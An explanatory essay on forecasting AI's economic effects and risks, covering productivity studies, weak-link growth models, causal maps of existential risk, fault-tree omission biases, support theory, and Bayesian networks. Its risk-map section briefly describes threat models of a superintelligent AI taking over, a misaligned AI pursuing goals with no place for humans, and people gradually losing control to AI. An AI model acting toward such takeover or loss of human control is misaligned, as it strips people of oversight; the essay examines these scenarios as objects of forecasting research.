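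Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the gains further towards finished products. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and matched each new user of AI tools with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Using an earlier year avoids comparing AI users with people who are quietly using AI too. They looked at tools that complete code as you type, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The combined effects per developer were:

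| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Brian Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software. The 30% therefore comes from the other two kinds of tool.

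Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. More new apps appeared from 2025 onward, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. Either the additional apps aren't very good, or people take time to find them, and the data don't show which.

This study counts how many code repositories each developer works on, but the earlier calculation needs the number of projects that customers will pay for. The study's 50% rise in projects therefore can't be put straight into that calculation, where it would give a 10% fall in programming work. The flat app usage counts somewhat against the demand route, but it covers consumer apps and leaves out software that companies commission or build for their own use. Neither study measured prices or employment. The evidence for the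 labour-saving route is now fairly good, but the arrow that determines whether programming work rises or falls is still mostly a guess.

### Weak links and economic growth

The shrinking gains in the table illustrate a more general pattern. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that each of us has access to 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. He calls the tasks that hold output back "weak links".

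Jones and Tonetti (2026) model this in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* The key quantity is the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is near zero, tasks are like bicycle wheels and frames, where extra wheels are useless without more frames. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for a shortage of any other.

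Let M be the output of the tasks that machines take over and H the output of the rest. With r = (1 − σ)/σ, total output Y satisfies

Y⁻ʳ = αM⁻ʳ + βH⁻ʳ

where α and β are weights. If σ is below 1, r is positive, so the first term falls to zero as M grows without limit. In a competitive market, that term's share of the sum equals the share of spending, s, that went to those tasks beforehand. Removing it leaves (1 − s) of the sum, and output rises by a factor of

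(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

This is the gain from making some tasks *infinitely* productive while the others stay as they are:

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (roughly software) | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.19× | 1.5× | 3.4× |
| 95% | 3.6× | 20× | 8,000× |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between inputs, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would make the American economy about 2% larger. Demirer and colleagues get the same formula for software production, where they estimate σ at 0.25. At that value, if a 1% increase in code raises the next stage's output by 0.5%, unlimited code would raise that output by only 26%.

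The limit disappears if σ is 1 or more, or if machines take over every task, so that no weak link is left. The table shows how much the outcome depends on σ. With 95% of tasks automated, raising σ from 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti mostly use, to 0.75 changes the outcome from a richer country to an unrecognisable one.

The table also assumes that software never helps to automate anything else. Their full model replaces this assumption with a feedback loop, in which automation helps people produce ideas and the ideas make further automation possible. If machines keep improving at the rate typical of American business since 1950, growth in this model rises only to about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income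 is not a literal forecast, but it shows that each round of automation in the model has begun to produce a larger next round instead of a smaller one.

Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast relies on a questionable input, ChatGPT's estimate of how quickly past tasks had been automated. They call this measurement "heroic." In their main results for American business, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, and the forecast is built on that figure. If the true pace of automation was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is also still a preliminary draft.

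The idea of weak links is more robust than these numbers, but any particular link may not stay weak. Human review was the bottleneck at the company He and colleagues studied, but within months of the order to double output, automated reviewers covered more pull requests than people did. A forecast that relies on a bottleneck therefore needs a reason why nobody will automate it or do without it.

### Maps of AI risk

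Jones also suggests that weak links may speed up AI's risks even while they slow its benefits. One possible reason is that a factory needs every stage to work, but an attacker needs only one gap in a defence. Researchers have drawn several maps of how such risks could develop, and each includes something that a chain like Carlsmith's six premises leaves out.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published its main report in 2022, tried to put the whole debate into one diagram. It builds on Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah's earlier diagram of the main disagreements about AI safety. The researchers divided the subject into connected parts, such as how people might build AI that matches human abilities, how fast it would then improve, and whether training could give it goals that nobody intended. They built the diagram in modelling software, so a user can enter probabilities and see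 what they imply.

A map's main advantage over a chain of premises is that one belief can feed into several others. The belief that technology advances in sudden jumps, which may have shaped several answers from Carlsmith's reviewers, stays hidden in a chain. On the map it is one item with several arrows, and changing it changes everything it points to. Two people who disagree about the total can also trace their disagreement to the item where it starts. The disadvantage is size, because a map with this many items has far more unknowns than facts, and Wright's warning applies in full.

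Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes pathways by whether the harm is abrupt or accumulates over time. The *decisive* hypothesis is that an abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that many smaller harms, such as disinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs, gradually weaken the institutions that help society recover, until an otherwise modest shock sets off an irreversible collapse.

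A chain can't represent this well, as a small calculation shows. Suppose AI does two units of damage to institutions every year in each of two societies, and the institutions repair a fixed share of all accumulated damage. In the first society they repair 20% a year, so the damage levels off at 2/0.2, or 10 units. In the second they repair only 10%, so it heads towards 20. If a collapse becomes possible at 15 units, the first society never reaches that point, and the second gets there after about 14 years. Someone who judged each year's harm separately would see no difference between the two societies, because the yearly harms are identical. There may also be a feedback loop if damaged institutions get worse at repair.

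The weakness of the hypothesis is that nobody knows where the threshold is, or whether there is one. Kasirzadeh leaves setting a threshold to other work. Without a known threshold, almost any bad news about AI can look like a step towards collapse. Measuring the rate of repair seems better, for example by tracking how long hospitals or election offices take to recover from a cyberattack and whether that time is getting longer.

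The most recent of the three maps comes from Sienicki and Sienicki's *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026). They distinguish three outcomes that people often confuse: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, in which people might still live comfortably. They then separate routes that pass through a catastrophe from routes that don't.

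A route through a catastrophe starts with a hazard, such as an AI with bad goals or a person misusing an AI with good ones. The harm has to reach the real world, spread widely, and get past every attempt to stop it. Even then, people might survive and rebuild, so the route also needs a step where recovery fails. In a route without a catastrophe, people might gradually hand over more decisions to AI, lose the ability to make them, and then lose any realistic way of taking them back.

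Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each arrow in their map needs its own argument. For example, evidence that AI could cause a disaster isn't evidence that nobody would recover from it, and evidence that people delegate decisions isn't evidence that they could never take those decisions back. The map also shows where a safeguard could block each route, which is usually harder to see in a list of premises. They don't estimate the probability of extinction.

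Dividing the routes also divides the probability, as the formula for a single premise did. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it becomes permanent, and a 3% chance of permanently losing control if there is no catastrophe. The total risk is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.03, or 3.7%. Halving the chance of a catastrophe would reduce this only to about 3.4%, because most of the risk is on the route without one. With different numbers, most of the risk could come through a catastrophe instead, so anyone choosing between safeguards needs at least a rough idea of how the risk is split.

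Kasirzadeh's accumulative pathway is gradual, like the quiet route, but it ends in a sudden collapse. On this map it therefore passes through a catastrophe, and better preparation for recovery could still help. That preparation would do little for people on the quiet route, who give up control without any disaster. They would need to have kept the power to reverse the decision.

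## Finding the pathways left out

A causal map contains only the routes that somebody thought of. A tidy diagram tends to look complete, and people are bad at noticing what it leaves out. They are also influenced by how the map divides the routes it includes.

### A car that won't start

A *fault tree* is a diagram of the ways something can go wrong, with a branch for each main kind of failure and the specific causes listed underneath. Engineers use fault trees to study systems such as nuclear reactors. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing.

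In one experiment, people saw a tree diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six named branches, including the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Some people saw a version without three of the named branches. Everyone was told in the instructions that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch.

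Anyone who noticed the gap should have moved the missing branches' share into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results:

| Who took part | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
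| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first row, the share assigned to "other" should have risen by 39 points but rose by only about 6. Most of the missing share went to the branches people could still see, so the battery's share grew from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, made only 41% of the necessary adjustment. Their figures are imprecise because only 13 of them saw the full tree and 16 saw the cut one.

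In a second study, people who saw a fault tree with branches removed also thought that cars failed to start less often than people who saw the full tree did. Leaving pathways off a map can therefore lower the estimated probability of the outcome, as well as distort the share assigned to each pathway.

*Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter for intelligence analysts, points out that the car problem was simple and well organised, and that gaps are probably harder to notice in intelligence work. They are surely harder to notice in forecasts about AI too, since nobody has 15 years' experience of what is being forecast.

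Researchers disagree about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The main one was that people don't think of causes they can't see. Unclear categories also contributed, because people couldn't tell which branch a cause belonged to. The third explanation, that people trust the tree because it looks credible, accounted for none of the effect.

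*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* proposes a different explanation: people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. This would also explain another of the 1978 results, in which people judged a branch more important when it was split into two. The tendency towards equal shares was weaker among people who knew the subject well, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. It can hardly be the whole explanation for the car experiment, though, because an even split of the cut tree would have given "other" 25%, and both groups of students gave it less.

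Splitting probability equally between categories can also mislead people when there is no diagram. Someone who asks "will this plane be hijacked or not?" has two categories, which pulls the estimate up towards 50%. In *The Impact of Extreme Events in Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Fox suggests that the risk seems much smaller to someone who thinks of the plane as one of 20,000 American flights that day.

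### Listing the parts makes the whole seem likelier

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler built a general theory from results like these in *Support Theory (1994)*. They propose that people attach probabilities to *descriptions* of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. If s(H) is the support a person finds for hypothesis H, and s(A) the support for its alternative, then

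judged P(H) = s(H) ÷ [s(H) + s(A)]

Listing the parts of H reminds people of possibilities they had forgotten and makes the rest more vivid, so the support for H, s(H), usually goes up. Suppose someone gives "AI causes a disaster by 2040" a support of 2 and "it doesn't" a support of 8, and so judges the probability of a disaster to be 20%. If a list of possible disasters doubles the first figure to 4, the probability rises to 33%. If a list of safeguards then doubles the second figure to 16, the probability falls back to 20%, though the person may have learned nothing new from either list.

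Doctors do this too. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford about a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" 69% in total, although together these cover the same possibilities. The second group also gave gastroenteritis 16%, compared with the first group's 31%.

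The longer list probably helped there, since appendicitis is an obvious thing to consider for that kind of pain. In another experiment, detail made the estimates worse. Fifty-two expert physicians read about a 67-year-old man who had had a heart attack, and each judged the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
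| Lives one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| **Total** | **164%** |

Separate groups of physicians each estimated the chance of a different outcome for the same patient. Exactly one of the outcomes had to happen, so the estimates should have added up to 100%. They added up to more, because every group's estimate was higher than the rate in published research. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital for the same patient, the two averages added up to 99%. Four separate forecasts of when AI will reach some milestone, each for a different range of years, could easily have the same fault as the physicians' estimates, and adding them up would reveal it.

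The effect can also change what people do. According to Fox, people offered to pay more for insurance covering hospital treatment for "any disease or accident" than for "any reason", although the second policy includes everything in the first.

However, listing parts doesn't always raise the estimate. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, asked 162 students to judge probabilities, such as the chance that Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, hates some types of pets. The average answer was 56% when the questions named no examples, 57% when they named a typical example first ("tarantulas or some other types of pets"), and 45% when they named an untypical one ("horses or some other types of pets"). Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*,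 also found departures from support theory in both directions, including in some cases with only two possibilities, where the judgments should add up to 100% under the theory.

So a list of AI disasters that begins with the strangest one might make disaster seem less likely than no list would. These experiments used everyday topics, though, so the result may not carry over to AI. The safer conclusion is that a map can mislead both by leaving pathways out and by describing some in more detail than others, and that both sides should get about the same detail. Someone who draws eight routes to a disaster and one box labelled "people prevent it" has already influenced the answer.

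### Adding up the routes

Suppose a map shows five routes to an outcome, each with a 10% chance. Simple addition gives 50%, which is right only if no two of the routes can happen together. If the routes are independent, then

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ = 0.41

or 41%. Arguments of this kind are called *disjunctive*, meaning that any one of several routes is enough. They can be very strong, but the 41% depends on two assumptions that are easy to miss.

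The first is independence. Suppose all five routes require some company to release an AI it can't control, which has a 15% chance. If that happens, each route independently has a two-thirds chance. Each route's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one is 0.15 × [1 − (1/3)⁵], or about 15%. The other four routes add only about five percentage points to the first.

The second assumption is that the 10% figures are real estimates. Someone who finds a route far-fetched may say 10% because 1% sounds closed-minded. If the true figure for each route is 2%, the total is also about 10%.

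| Five routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% each, never together | 50% |
| 10% each, independent | 41% |
| 10% each, with a shared cause that has a 15% chance | 15% |
| 10% each, always together | 10% |
| 2% each, independent | 10% |

One forum writer calls this a kind of reverse multiple-stage fallacy, because giving each route a middling probability makes the outcome look too likely when any one route is enough. The writer adds that people rarely do the calculation and instead say that "the case for X is disjunctive", leaving the listener to imagine a high total probability.

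A fairly simple way to check whether people are giving small figures out of politeness is to add to the list a route you are confident is negligible. If people give it 5%, their other small figures are probably inflated too. It also helps to ask for the total before showing anyone the list.

Safeguards that seem independent can fail together from a shared cause. Slovic and colleagues describe a single fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama that damaged all five emergency cooling systems, because the control cables for several safety systems ran close together. If each system had an independent 1 in 100 chance of failing, all five would fail together once in ten billion times. But a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disabled them all would raise that risk to at least 1 in 1,000. Anyone who lists five separate defences against a dangerous AI should check for anything that could defeat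 them all at once, such as a single AI model running all five.

### Ways to look for omissions

Intelligence agencies and businesses have developed several methods for finding what an analysis has left out. There is less evidence that these methods work than you would expect from their popularity.

In a *key assumptions check*, you write down the conclusion and every assumption it depends on, including unstated ones. For each assumption, you ask why you believe it, what could make it false, and what would happen to the conclusion if it were false. This resembles reconstructing an argument, but here you use each assumption to look for another pathway. For example, if the argument assumes that hospitals will need a doctor's signature, you ask how that could stop being true. Researchers have seldom tested the check on its own, so the case for using it is mainly that it takes little effort and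 makes assumptions visible.

A forecaster can start the search with a list of past omissions. Slovic and colleagues collected several kinds that experts have made, and one of the most useful is overlooking how people react to safety measures. Dams and levees made floods rarer, but they also encouraged people to build on flood plains, and average yearly damage rose. A forecaster could likewise ask whether a reassuring safety test will lead companies to give an AI more access. Experts have also overlooked human error, slow harms that build up unnoticed, and parts that work separately but fail as a system.

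The *analysis of competing hypotheses* is a longer procedure in which you list every reasonable explanation or outcome, list the evidence, and put both in a grid. You then take one piece of evidence at a time and judge how well it fits each hypothesis. Evidence that fits them all equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help you choose between them. You try to reject hypotheses instead of confirming a favourite, and then check whether the result depends on one or two pieces of evidence that could be wrong.

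For example, AI companies have been paying publishers for text. That fits the hypothesis that progress will stall for lack of text, and it fits equally well with the hypothesis that text is scarce but has good substitutes. A forecaster who considered only the first hypothesis would count the payments as evidence for it.

The former CIA analyst Richards Heuer developed the method. Later trials don't support his claim, in the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, that it is a "surprisingly effective, proven process". David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) compared intelligence analysts newly trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Both groups gave higher probabilities when a possibility was split into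 parts, as support theory predicts. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) examined the written work of 50 analysts and found that those trained in the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that the method reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, was mixed.

Some classroom evaluations of software for the method have been more favourable, suggesting that the software can reduce confirmation bias, although working in a group can reduce or increase the bias depending on who is in it. The grid still seems a reasonable way to find a missing hypothesis, but completing one is no reason to trust the probabilities more. In the 2018 study, the researchers got better results by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

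The psychologist Gary Klein designed the *premortem* for project teams, who imagine that their plan has already gone badly wrong. Each person spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure, and then the group reads them out in turn. For a forecast, you would imagine that the date has passed and the forecast was wrong, and then write the history of how that happened. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 people assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan more than other methods, such as listing its strengths and weaknesses.

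The trial measured confidence, though, not whether people found the real problems. Explaining how something could happen makes it seem more likely even when it isn't, so a premortem might also reduce confidence in a good plan. It is best used to collect pathways, after writing down a probability for the outcome.

You can also ask someone who disagrees with you to draw their own map for the same outcome and date, without seeing yours. You then compare the two, starting with routes that appear on only one. A colleague pretending to disagree is a weaker substitute. In an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues (2001), a sincere dissenter stimulated other people's thinking more than any of three kinds of devil's advocate. The experiment was about producing ideas, so it doesn't show that sincere dissent makes forecasts more accurate.

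### Leaving room for routes nobody has listed

Some routes will escape every search, so the forecast needs a reserved share for them. Let L be the chance that the outcome happens by a listed route, and u the share of such outcomes that come by an unlisted one. If the routes rarely overlap,

total = L ÷ (1 − u)

With L at 12% and u at 30%, the total is about 17%. Choosing u by feel can make the total much too low. In the first row of that table, the fault-tree students set u at 14%, but the correct value was 46.8%. Their figure multiplies the listed causes by 1.16 instead of 1.88, so a total based on it would be 38% too low.

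A record of past cases is a better guide where one exists. You can collect old forecasts of a similar kind, find the cases where the outcome occurred, and count how often it came by a route missing from the original list. If that happened in 6 of 20 cases, u is 30%. Engineers in 1980 seldom calculated the chance that a new dam would fail, but Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 failed when first filled. That rate includes failures from causes that nobody would have thought to include in a diagram.

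AI forecasters rarely have twenty comparable cases, so the probability they reserve for missing pathways will be partly a guess. It should probably be larger than feels natural, because when people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time, according to the same authors. One reserve is enough for the whole map, since several "other" categories can add up to far too much, as they did in Kaufman's early list of obstacles to cryonics.

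### The argument from scarce training text

A popular argument for a slowdown in AI shows how much a map can omit:

1. Language models improve because developers train them on more human-written text.
2. The supply of new text will soon run out.
3. So progress will stall.

The second premise has a respectable source. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2022 that high-quality text would probably run out before 2026. In 2024 they put the usable stock of public text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected models to be training on all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. They argued that progress might continue anyway, through machine-written data, more efficient learning and other means.

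A key assumptions check on the step from 2 to 3 soon reveals ways around the obstacle. One assumption is that a model can use each text only once. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text, though the benefit faded with further repetition. Repeating text could by itself delay the shortage for a while.

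It also assumes that the text must come from people, but Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model, released in 2024, largely on text that other models had written. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that models deteriorate when each generation learns only from the output of the one before. Developers can reduce this risk by filtering the output and keeping human text in the mix.

The most important pathway left out was training through practice. A model can attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, and training can reinforce the attempts that succeed, without new human text. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training had raised one model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. The model had already learned from a huge amount of ordinary text, which practice supplemented rather than replaced. After training, models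 can also use more computation on each question, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024. Developers can use other material too, such as images, private documents and records of people working with AI.

AI kept improving, and few people who expected a stall would have predicted agents that finish long programming jobs. The premise about text may still be true, since Epoch's range runs to 2032, but the link from scarcity to a stall has failed so far. That link could still hold for work whose answers are hard to check, because practice is much harder there. Progress might also have been faster with unlimited text, but we can't tell from the record.

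Combining the probabilities of five routes around the obstacle takes the same care as combining those of five routes to a disaster. Suppose a forecaster in 2023 had given each route a 40% chance of being enough to prevent a stall. If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would work was 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92%. But all five need a great deal of computing power. If there was an 80% chance of having enough, and each route then had an independent 50% chance of working but no chance without it, the chance that at least one would work falls to 0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or 78%. A forecaster who noticed this shared need would have spent less time on text and more on the supply of chips.

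### When to stop adding routes

You could always add another route to the map, but each one takes time and may inflate the total. A new route is worth adding if it works through a different mechanism from the existing ones and could change the forecast enough to matter. "A model leaks from a company" and "a thief steals a model" may need separate boxes if you are choosing security measures, but one box is enough if you only want to know whether a dangerous model will spread. Ten more routes with a 0.1% chance each would add at most one percentage point in total, so they can stay in the reserve.

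Two independent lists give a rough idea of how many routes are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one person lists 10 routes, another lists 8, and 5 appear on both, the estimated total is

10 × 8 ÷ 5 = 16

Together they have found 13, so about three are missing. The true number is probably higher, because people tend to think of the same obvious routes, which inflates the overlap. Two friends who read the same blogs might produce identical lists that leave out half the routes. If a third person with a different background suggests only routes that are already listed or too small to matter, it is reasonable to stop.

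## Turning the map into a forecast

Planners usually need a probability, which a map of plus and minus signs doesn't give. A *Bayesian network* provides one by adding a small table of probabilities to every item, or *node*, in a causal map. The arithmetic is easy, but the tables are hard to fill in and grow quickly.

### A table for every node

A node's *parents* are the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Its table gives its probability for each combination of its parents' states. Multiplying one entry from each table gives the probability of a complete set of outcomes:

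P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁|its parents) × P(X₂|its parents) × … × P(Xₙ|its parents)

This is the product rule for a chain, except that each factor depends only on a node's direct causes.

This example uses three yes-or-no nodes from the map of programming work. L is "by 2030, AI cuts the labour in a typical software project by at least 30%". D is "the number of projects rises by at least 60%". F is "total programming hours fall". L has an arrow to D because cheaper projects attract buyers, and L and D both have arrows to F. The illustrative probabilities are P(L) = 0.7, P(D|L) = 0.4 and P(D|not L) = 0.1.

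| L | D | Chance of this case | Chance that hours fall in this case | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.084 |
| Yes | No | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.399 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0 | 0 |
| No | No | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.081 |
| **Total** | | 1.00 | | **0.564** |

The forecast is a 56% chance that hours fall. Where each project needs more than 0.7 times the labour and there are at least 1.6 times as many projects, the chance of a fall is zero by arithmetic, not judgement, because total hours would be more than 1.12 times what they were before.

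We can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If hours fall, the chance that AI saved a lot of labour rises from 70% to 0.483 ÷ 0.564, or 86%.

Learning that an event happened can change a forecast differently from causing it. If you learn that demand surged, the chance of falling hours is 0.084 ÷ 0.31, or 27%. If a government instead subsidised software until demand surged, whatever AI did, the chance would be 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0, or 21%. The first figure is higher because a surge without a subsidy is partly evidence that AI has cut labour, which makes falling hours more likely, while a surge caused by the subsidy is not evidence about AI.

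If every node is yes-or-no, a node with k parents needs 2ᵏ probabilities, so three parents require 8 and ten require 1,024. The small network above needed seven numbers, as many as it would take to give every combination of the three events its own probability, because every pair of nodes has an arrow between them. A network needs fewer numbers only when some arrows are missing. With 20 nodes and at most two parents each, it needs at most 80 numbers instead of more than a million.

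One common shortcut assumes that each parent can bring about the effect by itself, independently of the others. A node with ten parents then needs only about ten numbers, which combine like the probabilities of independent routes to a disaster. But the shortcut can't represent causes that are dangerous only together, or a cause that cancels another, as a surge in demand can cancel a saving in labour.

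### Extracting a network from a text

Researchers drew the earlier maps of AI risk by hand, which is slow, and some have since tried giving the work to language models. Meyer's thesis project, *AMTAIR*, does this in two stages. First, a model reads a text and lists the claims and the arrows between them. Then the software writes a question for every table entry, and a model looks for the answers in the text.

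Authors rarely give all the numbers a forecast needs. *AMTAIR* is designed to fill the gaps by assuming maximum uncertainty, which means 50% for a yes-or-no entry with no other information. The thesis calls these estimates conservative, but in a chain of required steps they lower the overall probability, so the default would automatically introduce Silver's mistake.

To see how well people do the same job, Meyer asked Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer to work separately on a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen about how present-day AI could add to existential risk. *Bucknall Case Study*, an appendix to the thesis, reports that they found the same main pathways but gave probabilities that differed by 20 to 30 percentage points. The 2022 paper contains few numbers, and a phrase such as "may intensify cyber warfare" could reasonably mean anything from 40% to 70%. Three successive links multiply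 to 6% at 40% each and 34% at 70% each, so two readers who agree on every arrow can get totals that differ more than fivefold.

Each person needed four to six hours, while Meyer puts the software's time at under two minutes. The thesis leaves systematic testing of the software's accuracy for later. The 70–80% structural accuracy it mentions is the level at which the tool would become useful, not a measured result.

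Other researchers have measured accuracy on related tasks, usually with an F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every arrow and adds no false ones. If a map has 20 arrows and a model draws 20, of which 11 are right, its score is 0.55. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) tested models on academic writing, and the best one averaged 0.535. *NoisyCausal* (2026) used examples made for the test, and GPT-4 scored above 0.85 on the clean ones. GPT-4 is an old model, and current ones probably do better on both kinds of text.

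Real texts are harder partly because authors leave things out. Truong and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast transcripts depended on at least one unstated premise, so software that records only what people say will miss many arrows. Their system tries to infer the unstated premises, but if it misses an arrow, people who check the finished map may not notice, as the fault-tree experiments showed.

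The system can also combine many speakers' arguments into a list of causal mechanisms. On existential risk, the most common pessimistic mechanism was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which appeared in 14 chains from 12 speakers. The most common optimistic mechanism was that superintelligence has no credible near-term path, which appeared in 10 chains from 10 speakers. A forecaster can use these counts to decide what a network should include, but they aren't probabilities, because one podcast's guests may have read the same books.

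Meyer defends imperfect extraction in *Discussion*, another chapter of the thesis. Without extraction, people rely on unstated, conflicting mental models, and a failed extraction often exposes an ambiguity in the text. A more basic objection is that exact numbers give a false impression of knowledge. Meyer grants that this is a fundamental objection to formal risk assessment, but thinks the software's design can address it. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using tools besides probability. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star, and three other sides might have one. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, but could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly ignorance of this kind, and that two numbers describe it better than one.

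For the three links above, that would mean reporting "6% to 34%", which is more honest than a single figure of 17%. But a government deciding how much to spend still has to act as if some figure in the range were right.

### Choosing the questions that would move the forecast

You don't need to fill every table if a few early events would settle much of the question. The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding those events. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a simplified Bayesian network that people can learn to use in about ten minutes. The network has one final outcome, U, and a few earlier events that would make U more or less likely.

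Suppose you think that U has a 20% chance. An early event, E, has a 30% chance, and if it happens you would raise U to 50%. The average of your two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal your present one:

0.20 = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × P(U|not E)

So P(U|not E) = (0.20 − 0.15) ÷ 0.7, or about 7%. If E doesn't happen, your estimate has to fall by nearly two-thirds. People often forget to lower their estimate when an event they said would alarm them doesn't happen.

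The same equation sets an upper limit on P(U|E). With these figures, the limit is 0.20 ÷ 0.30, or 67%, because a higher value would make P(U|not E) negative. McCaslin and colleagues checked for this in their survey and asked people to revise answers that broke the rule.

They score a question by how much of the uncertainty about U its answer would remove on average. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability p is its *entropy*:

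h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is certain. The share of uncertainty that E removes is

1 − [P(E) × h(P(U|E)) + P(not E) × h(P(U|not E))] ÷ h(P(U))

In the example, that is 1 − (0.3 × 0.69 + 0.7 × 0.26) ÷ 0.50, or 22%. The table compares E with two other events, again with U at 20%:

| Chance of the early event | U if it happens | U if it doesn't | Uncertainty removed |
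|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 7% | 22% |
| 1% | 90% | 19% | 2% |
| 50% | 22% | 18% | 0.25% |

Waiting for the event in the middle row teaches you little because it probably won't happen, though it would be terrifying if it did. The event in the last row may well make headlines, but it has little bearing on U.

To find good questions, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record on short-term questions. In each interview, which lasted about an hour, the interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then looked for earlier events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate. The researchers offered $1,000 for questions that proved to be among the best, and used the suggestions to write 75 questions with precise rules for settling them.

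Eight superforecasters then spent about a minute on each question. The researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views well, to choose a shorter list for more careful forecasts. That screening worked poorly for the experts. A question about AI making purchases on its own, which the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

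The superforecasters' top question was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people by 2050 and a panel of experts would then judge that the world's response had not noticeably reduced the risk. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty on average, a figure raised by one person's strong opinion. A popular question from forecasting websites, about a bet on whether a machine would pass the Turing test, removed 0.27%. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average as popular ones from the websites.

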